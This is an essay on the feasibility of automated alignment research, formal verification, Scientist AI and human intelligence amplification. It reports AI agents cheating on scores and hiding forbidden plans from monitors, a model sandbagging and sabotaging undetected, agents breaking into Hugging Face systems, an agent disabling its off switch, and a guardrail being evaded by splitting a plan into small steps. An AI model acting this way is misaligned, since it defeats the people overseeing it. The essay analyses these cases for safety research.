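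### Research with no score to raise

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on that kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how well people can control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was how to tell when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for model fees and access to rented GPUs. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

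The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their two papers. The graders still rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Poor judgement was the main cause. The agents' opening hypotheses resembled the original authors', but they dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tested a few possible warning signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of finding the new approach they needed. A bigger budget would not have helped, because both agents left more than half their money unspent. Each rejected paper cost only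 about $1,000 to $1,200 in model fees.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the work, and they may have favoured their own way of answering the question. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further trials with newer models, which may do better.

Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents both here and in the study of ten failures, so a weaker model does not explain the contrast. The standard was higher, since a paper has to be worth publishing, while a training method only has to beat a baseline. The agents also had no reliable signal of which attempts were worth pursuing. Anthropic suggests that trying a great many ideas might make up for an agent's lack of research taste, but that can only work if there is a way to sort the good ideas from the bad ones.

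### The checking problem

Carlsmith classifies research by how people check it. In some areas, they check whether a single number improves. In what he calls normal science, experts have to interpret experiments, but new data and mathematics keep correcting their mistakes. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting, people can only think and argue, and they often fail to agree. Alignment includes all three kinds. For example, researchers can measure whether they have reduced a model's rate of sycophancy, but deciding whether the evidence as a whole justifies releasing a superintelligent system is largely conceptual.

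He is nevertheless fairly optimistic. His immediate goal is an AI that can safely do every kind of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence could itself do the research, and that it is probably much easier. He also suspects that most of the work needed to build such an AI is experimental, so AI can do a lot of it under adequate supervision.

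Some of those experiments could improve supervision. Carlsmith suggests withholding recent results in string theory from an AI's training, then asking physicists who know little string theory to recover the results with the AI's help. Researchers could compare many ways of questioning the AI, or of having two AIs argue opposite sides, to see which lead the physicists to the right answer. They could then use the best methods on questions where nobody knows the answer.

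In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute doubt that this last step is safe, even if AI systems don't sabotage the research. They argue that people systematically misjudge some alignment questions, and that an AI trained to win people's approval will learn to make the mistakes that people miss. Its errors may also look unlike human ones, which makes them harder for a reviewer to recognise.

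They also worry that many safety tests can provide less evidence than they seem to, because the tests may share the same flaw. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that a shared false assumption makes them all miss it, the overall chance is at least 5%. Ten thousand copies of one AI system, with the same training and blind spots, could run a huge number of tests that together provide no stronger evidence than a single test. Someone has to estimate how much the tests have in common, because no experiment measures it directly.

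Science usually recovers from such errors because later results expose them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the ether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light until experiments and a better theory showed otherwise. In alignment, the result that exposes the error might be a catastrophe. Carlsmith makes the same point by contrasting alignment with work on making AI more capable, where a failed training run costs money and the team tries again.

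The disagreement is mainly about whether supervision methods that work on questions with known answers will also work on questions without them. The string theory experiment would provide some evidence, but physics has right answers that other physicists can confirm, and this may not be true of a judgement that a new AI system is safe enough to release. Bowkis and colleagues also accept that human research has the same weaknesses to a lesser degree. Their argument is therefore a reason to keep people responsible for the final safety judgement and to distrust favourable results that accumulate quickly, but a much weaker reason to leave measurable problems to slower and more expensive human researchers.

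Chen and colleagues largely agree, and say they chose well-measured failures partly because work on those is safer to automate. They also worry that alignment may improve more slowly than AI's capabilities. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each needed half an hour of training, but some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days. Experiments on those failures would take much longer, while developers of more capable AI would still get quick feedback.

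### The evidence from 2026

Events at OpenAI in 2026 support both the optimists and the sceptics. The company released GPT-6 Astra in September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for the model reports that monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often with Astra as with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra was also better at staying within what users had authorised.

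But Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. The model has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI stresses that these were mostly artificial tests in which the model was following instructions, and the company found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning. Still, OpenAI describes the trend as serious, and the model's technical documentation, as quoted by The Stack, describes the fall in monitorability as "substantial".

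Astra's low rate of misconduct is reassuring only if monitors would notice misconduct, and in adversarial tests Astra could sometimes hide it. Models' reasoning may also continue to become harder to read. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its reasoning without writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning.

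In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. Automated alignment researchers have shown milder forms of the same behaviour. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score, but in eight cases it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that had to approve it. None of the cheating affected the reported results. However, research that relies on scores encourages such behaviour, and a more capable agent that pursued its score more strongly could do real damage.

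Later in September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Astra had improved on this measure only weeks earlier, so success with one model doesn't guarantee success with the next. But OpenAI did find the problem in testing and acted on it before release. Testers can observe whether a model stays within its authorised scope. Failures that a model hides or that nobody has thought to test for are harder to catch, and the shelved release provides little evidence about those.

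### Trusting a model and trusting a copied person

The case for emulation rests on what people already know about the person being emulated. Someone who has worked with a researcher for twenty years has seen her keep promises when it was against her interests and admit mistakes that she could have hidden. Almost none of this happened in a test, so she wasn't trying to impress an examiner. Other people also have the same kind of mind as she does, which helps them predict what she would do in a new situation. Nobody has comparable grounds for trusting an AI model that is a few months old and may be able to tell when it is being tested.

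All of that evidence is about the original person, so it applies to an emulation only if the copy is faithful and stays faithful for as long as it works. The first human emulations would probably be generic, so nobody would have known them for twenty years. Even a faithful copy would face situations in which friends have never seen the original person, such as running at five times normal speed, working alongside thousands of duplicates, or supervising the most powerful technology in the world. If slightly wrong learning rules changed the copy's temperament, the people who trust it might take a while to notice.

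AI models are much easier to test than emulated people. Developers can give a model the same problem thousands of times with small changes, inspect its internal workings, retrain it overnight and compare the versions. In principle they could test an emulation in many of the same ways, restarting it each time from a saved copy, but this would be prohibitively expensive. If each of the 54,000 tasks in OpenAI's simulation took an emulated person one hour, the test would cost between $430 million and $2.2 billion. The emulated person might also be conscious, and so have a claim not to be tested this way.

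An emulated researcher would also face the checking problem, because she would have to judge the same conceptual questions about AI that people find hard now. Colleagues would at least be better at spotting her human mistakes than the strange errors of an AI. But ten thousand copies of her would share all of her blind spots, so their agreement would be little more evidence than her opinion alone. A project would need to emulate many people who think differently, and pay for a scan of each.

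Carlsmith treats emulation, developed with AI's help, as a fallback in case neither humans nor AIs can solve alignment. He thinks it unwise to count on this because it could require holding back more powerful AI for a long time. The people whose judgement an emulation would reproduce can already supervise AI agents for roughly $150 an hour. Copying them would become useful only when they no longer had enough time for all the work that needed their judgement.

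## Could AI be designed so that its safety does not depend on training it well?

Even careful testing can miss a failure in a trained model, either because the model's behaviour during tests conceals it or because nobody thought to look for it. Several research programmes therefore try to make safety depend less on training. Guaranteed safe AI would check an AI system's outputs mathematically before they affect the world. Scientist AI would learn to make predictions without acquiring goals. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what a goal-directed mind is and what would make one safe. Of the three, only guaranteed safe AI would make safety independent of how well the training went, and so far it suits only systems that engineers can describe precisely.

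### From a specification to a certificate

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. They want the developers of dangerous AI systems to prove safety in advance, and they propose doing it with three components:

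- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. It has to allow for uncertainty, including events to which nobody can assign a probability.
- The **safety specification** is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** is a program that produces evidence, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

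As a small example, suppose a neural network controls a large battery that keeps a power grid's frequency near 50 hertz. The numbers below are invented.

1. Engineers write the specification: the frequency must never be more than 0.5 hertz away from 50.
2. They write the world model. If x is the current deviation from 50 hertz, the deviation one second later is x + u(x) + d. Here u(x) is the correction that the network makes with the battery, and d is the disturbance from changes in supply and demand. The engineers assume that d never exceeds 0.1 hertz in either direction.
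3. An AI system proposes a certificate, which in this case is a range that the frequency can never leave. It claims that if the deviation is at most 0.4 hertz now, it will still be at most 0.4 hertz a second later. If so, a grid that starts within the range stays there forever and meets the specification.
4. The verifier checks the claim. Since the disturbance can add at most 0.1 hertz, x + u(x) must lie between −0.3 and 0.3 for every x from −0.4 to 0.4. The verifier can't try infinitely many values, so it divides the range into short intervals and calculates the largest and smallest corrections the network could make in each. If the claim fails somewhere, the engineers retrain the network and try again.

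A network that cancels half of any deviation would pass the check easily, because the deviation left before the disturbance is never more than 0.2 hertz. The check doesn't depend on how the network was trained. If the training was bad, or even sabotaged by an AI that helped with it, the network would either fail the check or still be safe in the world model.

The guarantee can also be a probability. Suppose the engineers can show only that the disturbance has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of exceeding 0.1 hertz in any second. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the chance of breaking the specification in a year is at most about 3%.

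A real grid has many more variables, so a certificate for it would be much harder to find. In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann suggests training a second neural network to serve as the certificate. Finding such a certificate may take a lot of computing, but checking it takes far less.

### What a proof about a model leaves out

The most obvious objection is that real environments don't match their models exactly. If a power station failed and pushed the frequency down by 0.3 hertz in one second, the deviation in the example could reach 0.6 hertz. The proof would still be correct about the model, but the grid would be outside its safe limits.

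Dalrymple and colleagues reply that designers can build a world model to overestimate what might go wrong. Ammann would add a monitor that compares the model with what is happening, and a backup controller that takes over when the two differ. In the example, the monitor would detect the power station's failure, though perhaps a second too late. These are good answers for a grid, since engineers know a lot about how grids fail. They are much weaker for a general-purpose AI that advises millions of people, because nobody has a comparable model of what those people would do with the advice. If the model allowed for every possible reaction, the verifier would have to reject almost everything the AI proposed.

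The specification may also leave out things people care about. A controller that could disconnect customers might keep the frequency steady by cutting off a hospital. Engineers could add a rule about hospitals, but they would also have to think of care homes, water pumps and people on ventilators at home. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once, or a range weighted by probability. Ammann's programme also funds research on how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable.

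Specifications are easier to write for narrow jobs. A battery controller can do only a few things, so people can list most of the ways it could cause harm. The specification for an AI that can do anything a person can do with a computer would need to include something close to a full account of what people value. Researchers have never written one, which is partly why developers train models on human judgements instead.

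### Does it help that AI can now write the proofs?

A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language so that a small program, the proof checker, can confirm every step. If the checker works, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why. This is valuable for AI safety because people can use proofs from an AI they don't trust. The automated alignment researchers described earlier sometimes cheated to raise their scores, but a working checker rejects an invalid proof however persuasive it looks.

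Formal proof has already made real systems safer. In a project run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a manned helicopter. But the effort of writing proofs grew steeply with the size of the system. Ammann expects AI to change this, and cites recent systems that write formal proofs at the level of mathematics olympiads. AI has also made the need for proof more urgent because, by her account, agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months.

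Making proofs easier to produce removes a bottleneck, but probably the easiest one to remove. Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that sorts a list, and specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the AI can prove that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. That omission is easy to spot, but a similar one in a specification thousands of lines long might not be. If an AI writes the specification too, reviewers must again judge work that no program can check for them.

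Ammann similarly says that as proof-writing scales up, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must then examine carefully. Someone also has to confirm that a proof applies to the software that is actually running.

In cybersecurity, the main obstacle to provably secure software may have been the labour of proving it secure. A rule such as "no program may read another program's memory" is short and stays the same for years. Software that provably obeys such rules would also make it harder for AI agents to break out of their test environments, but it would not change the agents' goals.

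### A British programme that changed its aim

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in critical industries with a "gatekeeper" that let through only verified outputs. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

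ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for the machine-learning part of the plan, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The money now goes to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. ARIA also dropped a second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks, but the first-round projects will be completed. Ammann, who became programme director after David Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, says the programme changed direction because AI progressed faster than it had expected and an international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely.

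Most of the results ARIA has announced are groundwork. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes how a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains, and is now working with companies to test AI tools. ARIA has not reported a certified controller running on a real power grid.

The next milestone is in cybersecurity. Teams can apply at any time to build critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, and ARIA reviews the proposals in quarterly batches. The current batch closes on 31 October 2026, and ARIA plans to tell applicants its decisions on 30 November. The funded teams will work in eight-week cycles while a separate team tries to break what they build. The whole programme ends in late 2027.

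ARIA's budget for this work is less than the $100 million that Schons guesses it would take to emulate even a brain the size of a fruit fly's. The work can also produce something useful, such as a secure operating system, even if nobody ever verifies a general-purpose AI.

### An AI that predicts and wants nothing

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, attributes the risk to how developers train models. A model first learns to imitate people, who have goals of their own, and then learns to win people's approval. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative called Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would have no goals that depend on the answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the design.

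The training data would come from much the same sources as a language model's, but software would first turn most sentences into records of what somebody said, with the source and date. "The Earth is flat" would become "this person wrote that the Earth is flat", which is true and needs an explanation. The software would label only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs as facts.

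One part of the system, the Explainer, then proposes explanations as plain statements, always including the possibility that the original claim is true. Another part, the Predictor, estimates the probability of each statement. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability justified by the evidence and what seemed likely beforehand.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manufacturer claims its battery is fireproof. Before reading this, the Predictor gives a 20% chance that such a battery is fireproof. Manufacturers of fireproof batteries make the claim 90% of the time, but 50% of the others make it too. The new probability is:

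P(fireproof, given the claim) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.31

The claim raises the probability from 20% to 31%. A language model trained to continue the advertisement would probably just repeat that the battery is fireproof.

The Predictor must also learn only from a fixed dataset, never from what happens after people act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. Suppose developers reward a model whenever its published forecast of a bank failure comes true. The model could learn that forecasting a failure causes one by making customers withdraw their money. A model trained only on past records can still predict that its forecast would cause a panic, but nothing in its training rewards causing one.

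### How it could veto another AI's action

The first planned use is as a guardrail for ordinary AI agents. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes this as a simple question of whether an action is likely to cause harm. If it is, the system rejects the action. The system needs no goals to answer the question, just as a weather model needs no preference about rain to forecast it.

The 2026 paper makes the rule more exact. The Predictor estimates the odds of a particular harm if the action goes ahead and the odds if it doesn't. The guardrail blocks the action when

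log(odds of harm with the action) − log(odds of harm without it) > α

where α is a limit that people set. Suppose they allow an action to double the odds at most, so that α is log 2. An action that raises the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 multiplies the odds by about ten, and the guardrail blocks it. But a clever agent might split a dangerous plan into ten steps, each of which multiplies the odds by only 1.9. Together they would multiply the odds by more than 600. The guardrail therefore has to judge each step in light of the agent's earlier actions, and recognise where the plan is heading.

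This requires a very capable Predictor. Bengio said in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. People then have to be confident that the Predictor itself is not deceiving them.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a deceptive Predictor would be very unlikely. To help a harmful plan succeed, it would have to underestimate the danger in many separate answers, and do so consistently. They prove that, under certain assumptions,

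probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R measures how common dangerous Predictors are before training. It is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of training a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

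Nobody has measured either number. R is probably tiny among random networks, because a random network can't do anything complicated. But a useful Predictor has to fit the data extremely well, and dangerous networks may not be as rare among those that can model scheming people in detail. Bengio and colleagues recognise that their argument needs R to be small at every level of performance, and they argue that it is. They also argue that C is small, because training never rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world. Both arguments are about how training would behave, so the safety of Scientist AI still depends on training it well.

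The result has other limits. Bengio and colleagues list the requirements for the relabelling software but have no finished method for it. Their bound doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or attempts to trick the Predictor with hostile questions. It also measures danger by what the Predictor could reasonably infer from its data, so it could miss a hazard that the data barely mentions. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from Bengio's organisation LawZero, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

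### What LawZero has built and what it can afford

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit based in Montreal, in June 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it started with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months. LawZero (2026) announced in September that the Canadian and German governments would provide up to C$300 million for researchers, computing and a new office in Berlin. The Polish broadcaster TVN24 puts Canada's share at C$150 million and Germany's at €100 million (*Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*).

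The technology is at a much earlier stage than one would expect from its funding. LawZero's *Research* page lists papers on the theory and on related experiments with existing models, but no Scientist AI that outsiders can test. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio said LawZero's next steps are to train small models from scratch by the new method, compare them with ordinary models of the same size, and adjust existing open models to behave more like Scientist AI. He described the engineering as work for the coming year or two, and LawZero has announced no date for a working guardrail.

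The comparison of small models matters most, because it could show whether the method makes a model more honest without making it less capable. It would not show that a much larger model is safe.

### Can a predictor become an agent?

Turning a predictor into an agent takes very little code. A program lists possible actions, uses the Predictor to find the one most likely to achieve a goal, carries it out and repeats. If the goal is to make money, the Predictor may correctly predict that fraud would work best, and the combined system would then commit fraud even though the Predictor does not itself aim to.

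Bengio doesn't dispute this, and wants to build agents this way. The program would request the probability that an action both achieves the user's goal and keeps people safe. The goals would then be written in code that people can inspect, not hidden in the network. He told Wiblin that a modified training method could give such an agent the same kind of guarantee, but the proof published in July doesn't cover agents.

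Bengio's reply to the worry about hidden goals is reasonable, but it doesn't help against a person who wants an agent without the safety question. He accepts that someone could remove the guardrail or tell the AI to protect itself. He now thinks people using AI to seize power may be a more likely catastrophe than an accidental loss of control. An honest predictor might even help such people by answering their questions.

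### Would anyone wait for a safer design?

A safe design won't make the world much safer if most people use something else. ARIA's change of plan supports this objection. Its gatekeepers could have helped only if others had agreed to use them, and ARIA stopped counting on that about two years into the programme.

Bengio's main answer is that companies could keep their own models and add his guardrail to the agents they already sell. He also says that Scientist AI can use the same kinds of network and much of the same data as today's models. He thinks it might even be more capable, since a model that understands causes should cope better with new situations. Wiblin objected that, if so, companies would already be investing in it. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics and that fierce competition keeps companies focused on small improvements. Both explanations are plausible,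 but neither is evidence that the design would outcompete existing ones.

A guardrail also has to avoid blocking harmless actions. If it blocked 1% of them, an agent that takes 200 actions to complete a task would finish uninterrupted only about 13% of the time. Customers might well prefer a competitor's agent with a looser guardrail.

Training a Scientist AI from scratch at the scale of the leading models would cost billions of dollars, and C$300 million is far short of that. Adjusting an existing open model is much cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee, so the version that is ready in time may not have one. Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that he was increasingly confident of a solution "in a reasonable number of years". In the interview with Wiblin, he raised the possibility that it might not come fast enough. He said that success was not certain but that the stakes made it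 irrational not to try. That is a good reason to fund several approaches, but it doesn't help much in deciding how much of the money this one should get.

### Agent foundations and the turn to smarter people

Agent foundations research is about what people would have to know to build a goal-directed mind that stays safe as it becomes more capable, a more basic question than either programme addresses. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California did much of the early work.

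In the textbook account, a rational agent considers each possible action, multiplies the value of every outcome by its probability, and chooses the action with the highest total. This treats the agent as standing outside the world, like a chess player looking down at a board. A real AI would be a program running on a computer inside the world it reasons about. It couldn't hold a complete model of itself, and it might rewrite its own code or build a successor. MIRI hoped to prove that an AI's goals would survive such changes, and that the AI would let people correct it or switch it off.

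The off switch shows why this is hard. Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 100 and being switched off at 0, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off. Leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 90. If disabling the switch reduces the total by only 1, the agent gets 99 by doing so, and it will disable the switch. If its designers also set the value of being switched off to 100, the agent would have no reason to disable the switch, but it also wouldn't give up any value to repair a broken one. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) examined proposals of this kind and found none that met all its requirements.

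An AI might approve a successor only if it could prove that the successor's reasoning was sound. But Löb's theorem implies that a consistent and sufficiently powerful proof system can't prove that everything it proves is true, so the AI couldn't give a general proof that a successor using the same system was trustworthy.

One of the field's successes, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016), gives a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The method is far too slow to use, and it was never meant as a design for safe AI. In 2024, MIRI announced that it would concentrate on policy and public communication, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time without a halt to AI development.

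Some MIRI researchers concluded that the problem needs smarter people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has argued for stopping the development of more capable AI and using the time to increase human intelligence. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, now promotes reprogenetics. On this view, the field needs new concepts, which more work by people of similar ability may not produce.

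Slow progress is only weak evidence for that conclusion. Few people have ever worked on these problems full time, so the field may have needed more researchers as much as cleverer ones. Small groups and individuals work on agent foundations with grants, and there is still no central budget or dated milestone. AI that writes proofs could help them explore a conjecture once they have stated it, but much of their difficulty has been in finding the right thing to state.

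## Could genetic selection or editing produce better problem-solvers in time?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who moved from agent foundations to reprogenetics, hopes that letting parents choose or change their children's genomes will produce people who can solve the problems his old field could not. Companies already sell a weak form of reprogenetics, which might raise a child's expected IQ by two to seven points. The strong form needs a step in cell biology that nobody has achieved with human cells. The children would then take 15 to 20 years to grow up, so even if the laboratory work succeeded quickly, they would not be able to help before the late 2040s.

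### The argument for starting with babies

In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen argues that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. (HIA, or human intelligence amplification, is any method of raising people's own ability to solve hard problems.) He thinks building an AI that causes havoc takes much less understanding than building one that does good, just as cutting a patient open takes less knowledge than performing surgery. Like Carlsmith, he points out that alignment researchers may get no chance to learn from a serious failure. They would then have to get it right by thinking, which more intelligent people do better.

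Benson-Tilsen also uses Bostrom's reversal test. Hardly anyone believes that making people less intelligent would lower the risk from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the best one, so more intelligence would probably lower the risk. He says this isn't a proof. It also doesn't show how large the benefit would be, which a funder needs to know.

*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* proposes creating many people whose abilities are seven standard deviations above average. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so this corresponds to an IQ of 205. On a bell curve, about one person in a trillion would score that high, so probably nobody ever has. Benson-Tilsen chose this target because he believes the philosophical problems are too hard for the present population to solve within a few decades. No evidence connects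 that particular level of ability to solving alignment, and he calls IQ a very imperfect stand-in for what he wants. But a much smaller rise could still be useful if his diagnosis is right.

### How a score ranks embryos

Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them by less than half an IQ point. To find them, researchers compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people and estimate the effect of each variant. A polygenic score adds the effects up:

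score = β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + β₃g₃ + …

Here g is the number of copies of a variant that a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and β is the estimated effect of each copy. The best public scores explain a little over 12% of the variation in IQ between people, according to Benson-Tilsen.

A couple can use such a score during in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The clinic collects perhaps 10 to 20 eggs and fertilises the mature ones, and after five or six days a few have usually become embryos that are ready to implant. Technicians remove some cells from each, read the DNA and calculate the scores, and the parents choose. The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is:

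expected gain = (expected best of n draws) × 15 × √(variance explained ÷ 2)

The formula divides by two because embryos with the same parents have half as much genetic variance as unrelated people. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With ten embryos and a score that explains 12% of the variance, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.06, or about 5.7 IQ points.

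That overstates today's scores. Some variants predict a high IQ because parents who carry them also tend to have better-off homes. Embryos of the same couple would all grow up in the same home, so this part of the score doesn't help to choose between them. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, by the geneticist Sasha Gusev, puts the accuracy of the current IQ score within families at 4.9%. Based on a large study of siblings, he thinks that no score of this kind could exceed 14%. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives a higher ceiling of 33%, but that figure comes from studies of the general population, which can include the same effects of upbringing. The table puts these figures into the formula.

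| Variance explained | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% (current score within families, Gusev) | 2.7 points | 3.6 points | 5.9 points |
| 12% (current scores across the population) | 4.3 points | 5.7 points | 9.2 points |
| 14% (Gusev's ceiling) | 4.6 points | 6.1 points | 10.0 points |
| 33% (Branwen's ceiling) | 7.1 points | 9.4 points | 15.3 points |

Published estimates of the IQ gain from embryo selection differ mainly because they are based on polygenic scores of different accuracy. In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) expected significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They assumed a score whose IQ predictions vary among embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, so selecting the best of ten would gain 11.5 points. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani,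 Zuk and colleagues (2019) used the scores available by then and estimated an average gain of about 2.5 points.

Companies claim larger gains. According to *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by the co-founder of a gene-editing company, the start-up Heliospect offers a gain of three to seven points. A comment at the online magazine Aporia reports that another company, Herasight, has a website calculator that gives about seven points for the best of ten. By the formula, that gain would require Herasight's score to explain about 18% of the variance, which is more than Gusev thinks possible. Correcting for the inaccuracy of IQ tests might account for the difference, but an independent test within families would be better evidence than a company's calculator.

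All these gains are averages, and individual children vary widely around them. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that Karavani's team tested a height score on 28 families with grown children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five. Gusev notes that one person taking an IQ test twice in a month typically gets scores eight points apart. Some embryos also fail to implant, so parents can't always have their first choice.

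A gain of a few IQ points could still make a difference across a whole population. About 96,000 babies were born through IVF in the United States in 2023. If their IQs follow the usual bell curve, about 130 of them will score above 145. If every couple had picked the best of ten embryos, and this had raised the average by 5.7 points, the number would be about 420. That is roughly 300 more very able people per birth year, and all the assumptions behind this estimate are optimistic. Most of these people would go into fields other than AI safety, and none would be close to Benson-Tilsen's target.

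### More powerful methods

Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain from selection. A woman produces few eggs, but laboratories have made working mouse eggs from stem cells, and if the method worked in humans, a couple could have hundreds of embryos. With a genetic score that explains 12% of the variance in IQ, choosing the best of a thousand embryos would gain about 12 IQ points, only twice as much as choosing the best of ten.

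This limit exists because each embryo inherits a random mix of higher- and lower-scoring chromosomes, and selection has to accept the whole mix. Choosing each chromosome separately would produce a much larger gain. Suppose, for simplicity, that people had 22 pairs of equally important chromosomes and passed them on whole. If technicians could take the higher-scoring chromosome of every pair from each parent, the child's score would rise by about 3.7 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 for the best of ten embryos. With the 12% score, a rise of 3.7 standard deviations is a gain of 19 IQ points. Nobody can yet move intact chromosomes between cells in the way this requires.

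Repeated selection in the laboratory would go further by breeding cells instead of people. Benson-Tilsen describes several versions in *Methods for strong human germline engineering*. One of them would work roughly as follows:

1. Technicians grow stem cells from the parents and trigger meiosis, the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Each new cell gets a freshly shuffled half of a genome.
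2. They read the DNA of many of these cells and keep those with the highest scores.
3. They fuse two of the best to make a cell with a full genome, and let it multiply.
4. They repeat the first three steps for several rounds, each starting from the improved cells, without anyone being born in between.
5. They turn the final cell into an embryo.

Benson-Tilsen estimates that this could raise a score by more than ten standard deviations in a few months, for very roughly $100,000. But no one has learned how to trigger meiosis in cells that can keep growing in a dish. Benson-Tilsen says he is not a biologist, and his figures come from simulations of an idealised model rather than real genomes.

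*How to Make Superbabies* claims that 500 DNA edits could add about 50 IQ points, while choosing the best of 500 embryos would add only 12. Selection can rely on a genetic score without identifying which variants cause the effect, because neighbouring stretches of DNA are inherited together. An edit to a single letter has to change the variant that causes the effect, and geneticists are often unsure which of about five neighbouring variants that is.

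In the best experiment so far, reported by The New York Times (2026) in June, Dieter Egli and colleagues at Columbia University changed two genes in early human embryos, sometimes both in the same embryo. They used base editing, which swaps single letters of DNA without cutting through it, and found none of the extensive damage that had followed their earlier attempt with CRISPR, which does cut the DNA. But some cells kept the original versions of the genes, so those embryos were mosaics. A clinic can safely test only a few cells from an embryo, so it might approve one in which the edits had gone wrong elsewhere. Egli guessed that editing might be limited to around five genes. Even if each edit added the full half point, five would add 2.5 IQ points, less than choosing among ten embryos would add.

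Developers could avoid that limit by editing stem cells over many rounds, checking them after each round, and making an embryo only at the end. Like repeated selection, this requires turning a cell that has spent months in a dish into a healthy baby.

### The cell's epigenetic state

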